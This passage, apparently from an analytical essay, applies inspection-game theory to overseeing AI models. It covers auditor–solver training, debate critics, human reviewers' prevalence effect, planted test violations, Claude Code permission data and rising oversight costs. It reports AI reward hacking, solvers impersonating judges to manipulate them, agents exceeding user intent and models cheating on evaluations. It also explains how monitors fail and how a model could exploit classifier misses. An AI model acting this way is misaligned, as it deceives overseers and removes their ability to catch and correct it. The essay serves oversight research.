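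Moya and colleagues used audits to estimate which changes to the model would make hacks less likely, and added a correction in that direction to each update. When they audited every answer that passed, 97.2% of final answers were correct, compared with 95.2% when they audited a random quarter, which reduced the number of audits per run from 293 to 72. Auditing a quarter was probably enough because they made the correction at least as large as the ordinary update, however few hacks the audits found.

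This success may not carry over to larger models. Li and colleagues adapted the method to Countdown-Code, but in their only run it failed and hacking rose to 65%. The method leaves the weak score unchanged, so the ordinary part of each update still rewards hacks and the correction has to outweigh it every time. Li and colleagues had to modify the method to run it on their model, so their changes may have contributed to the failure.

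Auditing a random quarter of all passes is also very different from auditing everything in one quarter of the possible answers, because only the random scheme gives every hack some chance of an audit. Moya and colleagues tested the second scheme on a simulated learner by fixing in advance which answers the overseer could audit. Hacking remained common when this set was small and nearly vanished only when the set covered most hacks. Their guarantee that hacks will decline assumes that the audits cover every hack the model might produce, although partial coverage can be enough if the unaudited hacks resemble the audited ones.

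A predictable rule for choosing audits may create a similar gap. Wang and colleagues audited answers whenever two reward models disagreed by more than a fixed amount. They found 3.7% more answers just below that limit than a smooth distribution would contain, compared with 0.1% more under random audits. The difference was small and could be due to chance, and the targeted audits worked at least as well overall as random ones. More generally, training against a check can select for the violations it misses. This lowers d and raises the audit rate needed for deterrence, unless the developer keeps improving the check, for example by training it alongside the model.

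## Training the monitor along with the model

When a developer writes a fixed audit rate into a training program, the program keeps auditing at that rate however few hacks it finds. A second model that learns from its own reward when to check is not bound to a fixed rate. Like a discretionary inspector, it checks only while checking is worthwhile, and training makes it check less if staying silent brings more reward.

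Agarwal and colleagues analyse this arrangement as a game between a *solver*, which answers problems, and an *auditor*, which decides whether to challenge each answer. A challenge triggers a more thorough review, which shows whether the solver misbehaved, for instance by bluffing when it didn't know the answer.

### Why a better solver gets fewer audits

In the notation of the ticket table, misbehaviour gains the solver g, and the solver loses f if an audit exposes it. The gain comes from earlier training on human ratings, which can favour a plausible wrong answer over an admission of ignorance. The auditor pays c for each audit, earns b for each catch and loses e whenever it challenges a good answer. The equilibrium rates are

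v* = (c + e)/(b + e) and m* = g/f.

This is the earlier formula for false accusations in the case where every audit of an honest party ends in one (α = 1). With c = 5, b = 100 and e = 50, the violation rate is 55/150, or 37%, compared with 5% when false alarms cost nothing. (This and the other worked examples below are original calculations.)

As Agarwal and colleagues point out, the paradox of penalties applies here too. If a higher penalty makes the solver behave better, more of the audits turn out to be false alarms. Once fewer than 37% of answers are violations, the average audit lowers the auditor's total reward. Training then leads the auditor to audit less often, and the solver starts to misbehave again.

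The review can also be wrong. Suppose it rejects 80% of bad answers and 20% of good ones, and one answer in ten turns out bad when the solver meant it to be good, or the reverse. In the running example, the inspection rate needed to deter the solver then rises from 20% to 42%. These errors can also make auditing profitable when the solver always tries to give good answers, because 26% of audits still end in rejection. If the auditor earns 100 for every rejection and loses nothing for false alarms, an audit brings in 26 on average and costs 5, so the auditor challenges every answer.

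A developer would like the solver to behave and the auditor to stay idle. Agarwal and colleagues show that this is an equilibrium only if misbehaviour brings no gain. Changing the rewards can move the mixed equilibrium, but two learners may circle it without settling. They therefore propose changing the rewards of both models throughout training, so that neither settles into exploiting the other, but they don't prove that this converges.

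### A controller that changes the rewards

In the experiment, the solver and the auditor both started as Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a coding model with 7 billion parameters. The solver either wrote a Python program or declined the problem. The auditor read the program and either wrote a single test meant to expose a bug or stayed silent. The real test suite then showed whether the program was correct, so the rewards relied on a strong check of every answer.

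A controller chose among eight reward tables. One raised the solver's reward for declining from 0.1 to 0.55, and another raised the solver's penalty for a caught error from 1 to 1.8. A third raised the auditor's reward for a catch from 1 to 1.7 and cut its penalty for a false alarm from 1 to 0.55. Training ran for 80 rounds. In each round, the solver trained for 75 steps against a frozen auditor, then the auditor trained for 75 steps against a frozen solver.

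After each round, the controller scored the pair on held-out problems. A correct answer left alone counted 1, a caught error 0.5, a declined problem 0.1, a correct answer wrongly flagged −0.3 and an uncaught error −1. The controller favoured reward tables that had recently led to high scores, while still trying those it had less data on. It had to work slowly because a score is a poor guide to a reward table until the models have adapted to it. With about the same total training, 80 rounds did better than 160 shorter ones, and 40 longer rounds did better still.

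| Training | Wrong attempts as a share of all answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% |
| Rewards changed by the controller | 28.6% |
| Default reward table throughout | 59.8% |
| Simple right-or-wrong rewards throughout | 60.8% |
| Solver trained alone | 62.2% |

Each row after the first comes from a single training run. On 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent programming-contest problems, 56.75% of the controller-trained solver's answers were wrong attempts, compared with 84% for the solver trained with right-or-wrong rewards.

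Part of this improvement came from declining more often. When Agarwal and colleagues forced the solver to attempt every LiveCodeBench problem, it failed 99% of those it would have declined, compared with 85% of all problems, so it was declining the right ones. Its overall value score was still lower than the untrained model's. The scoring may explain this, because a caught error counts 0.5 and a declined problem only 0.1. Under this scoring, declining a problem instead of getting it wrong lowers the score if the auditor would catch more than 73% of such errors.

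### What the experiment says about the game

When Agarwal and colleagues tested the pair from round 46 of the run with the default reward table, the auditor stayed silent on 99.7% of answers, though it still had many errors to catch. The pair scored −0.166, and with a silent auditor the score can be negative only if wrong answers outnumber correct ones. The silence looks like the paradox, and the researchers explain that the auditor had too little reason to check once correct solutions became common, but that explanation doesn't fit a test in which most answers were wrong.

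The monitor may have stopped checking because its tests were unreliable. The default table gave it a penalty of 1 for a false alarm, 2 for an unusable test, and nothing for staying silent about a wrong answer. In the formulas, unreliable checks and heavily penalised false alarms raise the violation rate at which checking becomes worthwhile. The inspection game can therefore still explain the collapse, but the cause would be poor checks rather than good behaviour.

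An auditor that flags nothing also leaves the solver no reason to decline. Under the default payoffs, the solver earned 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a caught error, and 0.1 for either an uncaught error or declining. If the auditor catches half of the errors, the solver does better by declining when its chance of success is below 38%, but if the auditor catches none, attempting a problem is never worse than declining. In the other two comparison runs, declining and every kind of wrong answer earned zero, so those solvers had no reason to decline either.

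The average rewards in the controller's tables were different, at 0.17 for declining and 0.02 for an uncaught error, weighted by how often the controller used each table. With those averages, declining has the higher expected reward when the chance of success is below 16%, even without an auditor. Some of the drop in wrong attempts may therefore come from better average rewards, which a developer could have set in advance. The controller also used each table between 8 and 11 times, so it did little more than take turns among them, and its final estimates of their values were nearly equal. A run with rewards fixed at these averages and another that switched tables at random would help separate these explanations.

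Rewarding a solver for declining isn't enough on its own. In another run, a solver trained without an auditor received 0.1 for declining and nothing for a wrong answer. It learned to decline 97.5% of problems, which cut wrong attempts to 1% but left only 1.5% of problems solved. The solver in the run with changing rewards didn't end up declining nearly everything, though it isn't clear whether the auditor or the changing rewards prevented this.

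Most of the improvement came from the solver. Agarwal and colleagues paired solvers and auditors from different stages of the controller's run. The original pair scored −0.053 and the final pair 0.213. The final solver with the original auditor scored 0.176, while the original solver with the final auditor scored 0.085.

Agarwal and colleagues did not vary the penalty or the auditing cost separately, so their experiment is better evidence that a 7-billion-parameter model can learn when to decline than that the two rates follow the formulas. A wrong program is also not quite a violation in the game's sense, because a solver can choose whether to answer, but not whether its answer is correct.

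### Paying auditors who find nothing

Firms that audit AI companies may have too little reason to stay vigilant. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models auditors who can invest in good testing tools or save the money. In its main example, a careful auditor spends 1 unit more than a careless one and detects an unsafe company 60% of the time, while a careless auditor detects nothing. Companies see which kind of auditor they have before they decide how safely to work.

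The table compares two ways for a government to pay auditors. Under the first, an auditor earns 1.2 for catching an unsafe company. Under the second, every auditor receives 1.2 but must return it after missing an unsafe company.

| Companies' behaviour | Pay per catch: careful auditor | Pay per catch: careless auditor | Repay after a miss: careful auditor | Repay after a miss: careless auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
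| Safe only if the auditor is careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

When auditors are paid per catch, careful auditing loses money in every row. A payment above 1.67 would make it profitable against companies that are always unsafe, but those companies would then start acting safely, leaving auditors nothing to catch. In simulations where auditors and companies copied more successful peers, auditors stopped investing and companies behaved as if there were no auditors. In the ticket game, some inspection continues because passengers can't see whether an inspector is coming. Here, companies can see the auditor's quality, so a careful auditor finds no violations to be paid for.

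The second scheme pays auditors for deterrence. If companies are safe only under careful auditors, careful auditing earns 0.2 and careless auditing earns nothing. Careful auditing is the better choice here as long as the payment exceeds its extra cost. But if companies become safe whatever the auditor does, a careless auditor earns 1 more than a careful one. In the simulations, auditors sometimes became careless for this reason, and unsafe behaviour returned.

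Someone else also has to discover the misses. Bova and colleagues give this job to a government that monitors AI incidents, and they assume in their payoffs that it finds every miss. If it found only a quarter of them, a careless auditor would keep the money after three out of four misses, and the payment would have to exceed 4 instead of 1.

Agarwal and colleagues propose a similar check on a trained auditor. A judge, which could be a person, reviews every answer the auditor flags and a random share of the rest. If the review finds an error that the auditor missed, both models can lose reward. This keeps the auditor from hiding errors from the developer by never flagging anything. They have not tested the proposal. If the judge reviews only a small share of the unflagged answers, the penalties for misses would need to be large, which could make training as noisy as rare audits with heavy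 fines do.

### When the model and the overseer share an interest

The solver and the auditor have partly opposed interests. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models an AI agent and a human overseer who both want to avoid accidents and unnecessary oversight. At each step, the agent either acts alone or asks, and the human either trusts or oversees it. The human can correct the agent only if the agent asks and the human oversees at the same step.

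In the simplest version, the agent and the monitor receive the same reward. An unsafe action lowers it by 50, and asking and overseeing lower it by 0.1 each. The table shows this shared reward at a step where the agent's own choice would be unsafe.

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent acts alone** | −50 | −50.1 |
| **Agent asks** | −50.1 | −0.2 |

This table has no cycle, unlike the ticket table. Both sides prefer the lower right cell, and neither wants to leave it. But the upper left cell is also an equilibrium, because neither side can prevent the accident alone. Asking is worthwhile only if the human oversees more than 0.2% of the time. If asking lowered the payoff by 10, that threshold would be 20%. So when oversight lowers payoffs more, both sides can more easily learn to neglect it.

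Overman and Bayati prove that, under two conditions, the human never loses when the agent gains by acting alone instead of asking. First, the game must be a *potential game*, in which a single function rises or falls by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player changes its own behaviour. The ticket game has no such function, because the function would have to rise with each step around the cycle and still return to its starting value. Second, the human must not benefit merely from being asked. Both conditions hold when the human and the agent have identical rewards.

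With identical rewards, the safe pair of strategies that needs the least oversight is also an equilibrium, as long as neither side considers unsafe alternatives. To rule out unsafe strategies by a penalty instead, Overman and Bayati require it to exceed

(cost of asking + cost of overseeing)/((1 − γ)η),

where γ is the weight of the next step's reward relative to the current one, and η is the lowest chance of an accident under any unsafe strategy. With costs of 0.1 each, γ = 0.99 and η = 0.5, the penalty has to exceed 40. If oversight costs double, so does the required penalty. (The proof counts every accident at full weight although the reward discounts later ones, so the penalty may have to be higher.)

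The guarantee weakens quickly when interests diverge. If each side's reward differs from a shared reward by at most κ per step, the human can lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ) when the agent stops asking at one kind of step. With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this loss can reach 40, nearly as bad as an accident.

Overman and Bayati tested the game on simulated tasks with tools such as email and smart locks, using two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model as the agent and the simulated human. After training, the agent asked at 99.4% of risky steps and the simulated human oversaw 99.8% of them. At safe steps, these rates were 3.9% and 2.7%. This shows that the models can learn to coordinate, but the test involved no real people, and the training reward already included the harm from each risky step. Reward hacking is a harder case because a hack raises the model's score without helping the overseer,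 so the two don't share a reward unless the developer has already made the score match the intended task.

### A critic that always objects

A developer can also train the monitor as the model's opponent. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. The judge voted eight times on whether each answer was correct, and the solver's reward, r, was the share of votes in its favour. In the debate version, a critic argued against the solution before the vote and received 1 − r. The same model played solver and critic, and training improved it in both roles while the judge stayed fixed.

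The critic responds to every solution without deciding whether each one is worth checking, so it doesn't stop checking when the solver behaves well.

Without a critic, the solver learned to manipulate the judge, and its reward rose while its accuracy fell. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included text that impersonated the judge or a critic. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a solver trained on the true answers. Its accuracy also stayed near that peak, which matters because a developer without the true answers can't tell when to stop training.

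In preliminary runs, using a critic that didn't train alongside the solver worked no better than using no critic. Kenton and colleagues saw no clear cycling when they paired solvers with critics from nearby stages of training. Debate needed more training steps to reach its peak, partly because only half of each batch trained the solver.

This critic has the opposite problem to the silent auditor, because it gets more reward whenever the judge rejects a correct answer. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did. Without a length limit, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors.

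The critic's objections are therefore useful only if the judge can tell good ones from bad. With a deliberately weakened judge, the critic often invented quotations, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply made up for some of the judge's weakness. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) finds in a theoretical analysis that errors in the judge's feedback can disproportionately reduce what a model learns from debate. It also finds that training the debaters as opponents can work less well than training them to cooperate.

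## Human reviewers and the cost of their attention

The formulas so far assume that every check has a fixed cost and a fixed detection probability, d. That suits a computer running a test suite, but a person can put less effort into a check, which lowers d. People also miss a larger share of violations when violations are rare, even with no time limit. If an overseer relies on human reviewers, deterring violations may therefore make the reviewers less likely to catch those that still occur, which weakens the deterrent.

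### Rare targets are easier to miss

People searching images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with an artificial baggage search. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). Psychologists have since found the effect in searches for letters, road hazards and skin lesions.

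Experts at work also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, 2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's breast screening service. They spread the cases over nine months so that only about 1% of all mammograms showed cancer. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers in the laboratory.

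The readers also knew that the laboratory session was a study, so prevalence was not the only difference between the two settings. But people presumably try harder when they believe a patient's life depends on it, which would have worked against the result.

Detection may fall much further when a target is rarer still. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) analysed millions of searches by players of Airport Scanner, a smartphone game about baggage screening. Detection fell roughly with the logarithm of an item's frequency. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time (Association for Psychological Science, *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*). Because these frequencies are for individual items, a reviewer who often finds ordinary violations may still overlook an unusual kind.

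When targets are rare, searchers may give up sooner, demand stronger evidence before reporting one, or look in the wrong places. Some misses are simply wrong key presses. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) notes that people who keep answering "nothing there" can get into the habit of pressing that key too quickly. This seems less likely to explain misses by radiologists, who have to report on each case.

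Some of the decline in care may be sensible. Suppose catching a violation is worth 100 minutes of the reviewer's time, and each minute of looking has a 50% chance of revealing a violation that is still hidden. If 10% of items contain violations, the reviewer should spend up to three minutes on each item, which finds 88% of the violations. If 3% do, the reviewer should spend one minute, which finds half. If only 1% do, looking isn't worth the time. (This and the other worked examples in this section are original calculations.) Evans and colleagues also think the prevalence effect is usually adaptive, because it is wise to doubt a sighting of something very rare.

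By this reasoning, a greater benefit from catching a violation should also improve detection. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) found that unequal rewards for different targets helped people find the rare ones, although prevalence affected their searches more than reward did.

### When detection depends on the violation rate

Write d(v) for the detection probability when violations occur at rate v. The inspection rate needed to stop violations from spreading is then

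m = g/(f·d(v)).

Suppose reviewers detect 90% of violations when one item in ten contains one, and that this share falls by 25 percentage points each time violations become ten times rarer. The slope is invented. A line through the radiologists' two results would fall by about 11 points for each tenfold drop, while the smartphone players' results fall more steeply than 25. With the running example's g/f = 20%, the needed rates are:

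| Violation rate | Detection probability | Inspection rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 22% |
| 1% | 65% | 31% |
| 0.1% | 40% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 15% | 133% |

Violations cannot stay as rare as one in 10,000, because deterring them would then require checking 133% of items. If the detection probability were fixed, an inspector committed to checking slightly more than the threshold rate could end violations. But because reviewers detect a smaller share of violations as they become rarer, an inspector committed to checking half of all items can only reduce them to about 0.1%. Below that rate, reviewers miss more than 60% of the violations in the items they check, so breaking the rule becomes worthwhile again, and violations rise until reviewers are back to finding 40%. Even an inspector who checks everything is left with about 16 violations per 100,000 items.

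Imperfect checks make little difference to the outcome with a discretionary inspector. In the mixed equilibrium, 5.9% of items contain violations and the inspector checks 24%, compared with 5% and 20% when every check is perfect. Violations remain common enough to keep the reviewers alert, so the prevalence effect is mainly a problem for an overseer who wants almost no violations, for example because a single one could do great harm.

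The seriousness of the problem depends on how quickly detection falls as violations become rarer. If the line through the radiologists' two data points held at lower rates, detection would stay above 20% until violations were rarer than one in several million, and checking everything would be enough for almost any purpose. But two points are weak evidence for such a line. In this problem the number of checks stays the same and each check becomes less likely to catch a violation that is there, whereas an inspector who relaxes after a quiet period makes fewer checks.

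### Planting violations on purpose

Real threats are rare in airport baggage, so airports add fake ones. In *threat image projection*, software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who spots the fake learns immediately that it was a test. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many countries require the system, but that the inserted images sometimes look unrealistic. Airports use it mainly to train screeners and to identify those who perform poorly, but it might also improve detection directly, by making threats seem less rare.

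Wolfe and colleagues tested a related idea on newly trained airport screeners. Hopkin reports in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* that the screeners were better at finding banned objects in a set of images that contained many of them, and that the improvement lasted when the objects became rare again. In earlier laboratory work, Wolfe's group had tried seven remedies, including having people search in pairs and making them answer more slowly. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find rare ones, but these bursts also increased false alarms.

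In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) instead scattered planted targets through the task, much as airports do. In one experiment, 32 students searched screens of 24 letters for a T or an O. Without planted targets, they found 68.0% of the real ones. When the researchers added 50 screens with planted targets to the 150 ordinary screens, the students found 75.6% of the real ones, with no significant change in false alarms. Another of their experiments suggests that planting works by making targets seem more common, and not through feedback alone.

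Eye tracking showed that the students looked first at letters resembling the target that the researchers planted most often, and did not inspect more letters before giving up. This fits an earlier experiment, in which planting only one of the two targets did not improve detection of the other. Planted violations may therefore help reviewers catch familiar kinds of cheating without making them more likely to catch a new kind.

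In the worked example, planting a violation in one of every hundred checked items would keep detection at 65% or more, however rare real violations became. An inspection rate of 31% would then deter violations completely, and the inspector would have to plant only about three violations per 1,000 items. Real reviewers would probably need many more planted violations. In the letter experiment, a quarter of the screens were planted, which raised the share with a target from 20% to 40%, but detection improved by less than 8 percentage points. These results don't show how much planting helps when only one item in a thousand is a real target. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people read each mammogram.

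Planted violations can also help estimate the true violation rate, even if they don't make reviewers more attentive. Ordinary inspection records show only the product of the violation rate v and the detection rate d. Because the inspector knows where the planted violations are, the share that reviewers catch gives an estimate of d. If reviewers find violations in 2% of ordinary items and catch 40% of the planted ones, the true violation rate is about 5%. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how closely the planted violations resemble real ones, because reviewers who catch crude fakes may still miss well-hidden violations.

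### Paying a reviewer to pay attention

A reviewer who could find every violation still needs a reason to look. Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, studies monitors who would rather avoid the effort of monitoring and whose observations nobody else can see. In the example that opens the 2010 draft, Ann owns a restaurant and hires Bob to compare the till with the bills every night. If she pays him a bonus for reporting a mismatch, he can report one without counting, and if she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to count.

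In Rahman's solution, Ann takes money from the till now and then without telling Bob. On those nights she pays him only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't. Bob has to count the money to know which report will get him paid.

The same contract works for a reviewer of AI output. Suppose a careful check costs the reviewer 5, and the overseer plants a violation in one item in a hundred. Under Rahman's formula, the overseer pays 5/0.99 = 5.05 for passing an ordinary item and 5/0.01 = 500 for catching a planted one. A careful reviewer receives 10 per item on average and spends 5 on effort, leaving 5, the same as a reviewer who passes everything unread. Raising both payments slightly makes careful checking the better choice.

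The payment for catching a planted violation grows as planted violations become rarer, reaching 5,000 when one item in a thousand is planted, and Rahman acknowledges that real budgets are limited. The contract also fails if somebody tells the reviewer which items are planted. But it avoids a problem with making auditors repay their fee after a miss, which works only if someone finds the miss. The overseer already knows which violations were planted, and so can tell when the reviewer misses one.

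Planted violations must also do no damage. In Rahman's example of a worker and a monitor, the employer sometimes secretly asks the worker to shirk, which reduces output. An overseer of an AI agent can show the reviewer a dangerous command without running it.

### What users of a coding agent approve

Anthropic, an AI company, used this kind of test on people who oversee Claude Code, its coding agent. Claude Code edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer, and by default it asked the user for permission first. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

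An approval rate alone is weak evidence of how attentive reviewers are. If 3% of commands deserved refusal, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%. The rise from 93% could reflect safer models, less careful users or a different way of counting.

Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code in a test environment, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. In each session, it planted one permission request for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the request came early in the session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more others.

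If users catch 13.6% of violations, the average rate, checking every command deters an agent only if the penalty is more than 7.4 times the gain. Late in a session, when they catch 5%, the penalty has to be more than 20 times the gain. In the running example, the penalty is five times the gain, so checking every command would not be enough. Deterrence would require an inspection rate of 147% at the average detection probability and 400% late in a session.

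Real users may do better than these testers, who were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose from a bad command. But many users bypass some or all of the checks. By June 2026 about half of active command-line users had created a standing permission for some shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off.

*Auto mode* replaces most approval requests with a classifier, an AI model that checks each action and blocks those it considers risky. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, and its performance did not decline during long sessions. It blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only 6 that it allowed. Anthropic was testing its own product, which it made the default for several of its plans in August 2026, so it had an interest in the result. But small design choices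 are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

The classifier does less well on real mistakes. In Anthropic's March test, it missed 17% of 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. In most of those misses, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Anthropic therefore still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

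Automatic screening can also counter the prevalence effect by giving people fewer and more suspicious items to review. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. In 10,000 actions, a classifier that misses 17% of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocks 0.4% of the rest, as in the March test, would block about 8 dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. If people reviewed only the blocked actions, about one in six would be dangerous. But they would never see the dangerous actions the classifier missed, so an agent that learned to exploit those misses would evade both the classifier and the reviewers.

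Auto mode also gives a rough idea of how much the requests slow programmers down. Anthropic reports that, at business customers that adopted auto mode, the programmers who use it complete about 25% more code changes. Some of the difference may be because busier programmers are more likely to switch.

### Earned trust and fatigue

People also check less as they gain experience with an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Anthropic describes this as a steady accumulation of trust, but adds that some users may just be changing the default settings to suit their preferences. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it, which would raise the figure for those who remained.

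Users can reasonably check less when they have learned that violations are rare or can tell where they are likely, and doing so saves effort at little risk. Tired users also approve more, but without this knowledge. They are less likely to detect violations, yet they still spend effort on checks that find almost nothing.

The available data contain signs of both. Experienced users interrupted Claude in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users, so they seem to have switched from approving each step to supervising the whole task. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Someone who had stopped paying attention would be unlikely to reject so many plans. The testers' declining refusal rate looks more like fatigue, because the planted command was no safer after 50 requests than at the start. It could also be the prevalence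 effect, since testers who have seen 50 harmless requests in a row may expect the next one to be harmless too.

A better test would plant the same kinds of command at random points in real users' sessions. If detection recovers after a break, fatigue is the likely cause. If detection instead falls as an agent proves reliable and rises when an unfamiliar model arrives, users are adjusting to the risk. Measuring reading times would also help, because someone who trusts the agent for good reasons should still slow down at a command that deletes files.

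The most direct evidence of whether users check less out of justified trust or fatigue is how often unchecked actions cause damage. As checking declines, that share should stay low if the trust is justified and rise if users are only tired. Anthropic has published one comparison of this kind. Among sessions flagged by its safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and both figures exclude unflagged sessions. Following the same users over time, with a random sample of all their sessions, would give better evidence.

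Scrutiny also declines in older kinds of work. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, argues that workers try to save effort while managers press them to save money, and that these pressures move work towards the limit of safe operation. When several safeguards protect a system, neglecting one has no visible effect, so all of them can decay until an ordinary variation in somebody's behaviour causes an accident. One of Rasmussen's examples is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge after people in separate departments had each tried to cut costs.

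In an inspection game, the inspected party also responds to how closely it is monitored. Passengers start dodging fares when inspectors stay away, whereas a ferry does not become less stable because nobody checks it. An AI agent can change as the passengers do if its developer trains the next version on work that users approved. Every violation that a tired reviewer lets through is then treated as good work in training, so the violation rate rises as scrutiny falls.

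## Predictions for a trained model whose overseer's costs rise

Reviewers tire, tasks get longer, and AI models produce more work than people can read. An overseer may therefore pay more for each useful check every year. To see what the inspection game predicts, suppose that a check costs 5 today and 30% more each year. A violation still gains the model 10. Being caught still costs it 50, and each catch is still worth 100 to the overseer. The developer retrains the model often enough for both rates to settle between price rises. (The 30% is invented, and the worked figures in this section are original calculations.)

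The table compares two overseers. One is discretionary and checks only while checking is worth the cost. The other has committed to auditing just over 20% of outputs, as long as a budget of 2 per output allows.

| Year | Cost of a check | Discretionary: inspection rate | Discretionary: violation rate | Committed: share of budget needed | Committed: violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5.00 | 20% | 5% | 50% | 0% |
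| 1 | 6.50 | 20% | 6.5% | 65% | 0% |
| 2 | 8.45 | 20% | 8.5% | 85% | 0% |
| 3 | 10.99 | 20% | 11% | 110% | 100% |

After about two years and eight months, when a check costs 10, the committed overseer can no longer afford to audit 20% of outputs, and training starts to favour violations on all of them. If gains were spread evenly between 5 and 15 and the overseer always spent its whole budget, violations would instead start after the first year and reach 32% in year 2 and 59% in year 3.

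The discretionary overseer lasts more than eleven years, until a check costs 100. By then almost every output contains a violation.

### What the records would show

Over the three years, the number of violations that escape the discretionary overseer rises from 40 to 88. The yearly records would still look like those of a diligent overseer getting better at the job, because they would show a steady inspection rate, with spending rising from 1,000 to about 2,200 per 1,000 outputs and catches rising from 10 to 22.

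Checks can also become less reliable while their cost stays at 5. Suppose violations become harder to recognise, so that the detection probability falls from 100% to 46% in three years. The ratio of cost to detection probability, c/d, then grows by the same 30% a year. The last row of the next table combines this falling detection probability with a rising marginal cost, C′(m) = 25m.

| Change over three years, discretionary overseer | Violation rate | Inspection rate | Catches per 1,000 outputs | Checks that find a violation |
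|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks cost more | 5% → 11% | 20% → 20% | 10 → 22 | 5% → 11% |
| Checks detect less | 5% → 11% | 20% → 44% | 10 → 22 | 5% → 5% |
| Checks detect less, and marginal cost rises | 5% → 24% | 20% → 44% | 10 → 48 | 5% → 11% |

Violations, catches and total spending are the same whether checks cost more or detect less. An overseer whose checks detect less will inspect more often and find violations in the same share of checks as before, so its records may look even more reassuring. Its checks also stop deterring violations sooner, after about six years, when the violation rate jumps from 25% to 100%.

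If each additional check costs more than the last, a growing volume of work can do as much harm as a higher price per check. Suppose the same reviewers keep checking a fifth of all outputs while the number of outputs grows by 30% a year. If marginal cost is proportional to the number of checks, their most expensive check also costs 30% more each year. Violations then follow the table's first row, even though no individual output has become harder to check.

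A committed overseer can see a rising price in its bills, but a falling detection probability is much harder to notice because a model that commits no violations leaves its checks nothing to catch or miss. An overseer that fixed its audit rate at 25% and never tested its checks would lose deterrence within the first year. Planting violations to test the checks would reveal the drop in detection earlier.

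Outside tests may also miss a slow rise. The British government's AI Security Institute ran 475 tests on each model in a study of cheating, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. With 475 tests, the margin of error around a 5% violation rate is about two percentage points, which is more than the first-year increase in the scenario. The study found cheating rates of 14.1%, 11.4% and 12.6% for three successive OpenAI models, and these differences could also be due to chance.

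The number of catches also depends on how hard people look. Three audits of Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles for testing AI models, found cheating in about 0.3% of logs, 3.4% of successful runs and 37.1% of successful runs. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), the source of the last figure, looked for more kinds of cheating than the earlier audits and gave the models no instruction against it. It also tested different models, so the three figures are almost no evidence of a trend. Similarly, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list kept by the AI testing organisation METR, contained 44 cases of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions. METR adds cases as it finds them, so a longer list could mean more violations or more searching.

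One experiment suggests that an AI model can behave like the discretionary overseer. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had an AI reviewer check briefs, each containing nine figures from company filings. When told the true error rate, the reviewer checked either everything or almost nothing, switching between the two near the rate at which the stated costs broke even. When Lijo understated the error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. The experiment tested a single model with costs written into its instructions, so other overseers may respond more gradually.

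### Whether checking does get more expensive

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the cost of having an AI do a task is diverging from the cost of verifying the result, because more computing power lowers the first while human time limits how far the second can fall. They also expect a shortage of qualified reviewers, because automating junior work removes the practice that turns beginners into experts. They argue that firms will then find it rational to deploy unverified work. In the notation used here, a firm's b covers only its own losses, so the firm may stop checking when the rest of society would still want it to continue.

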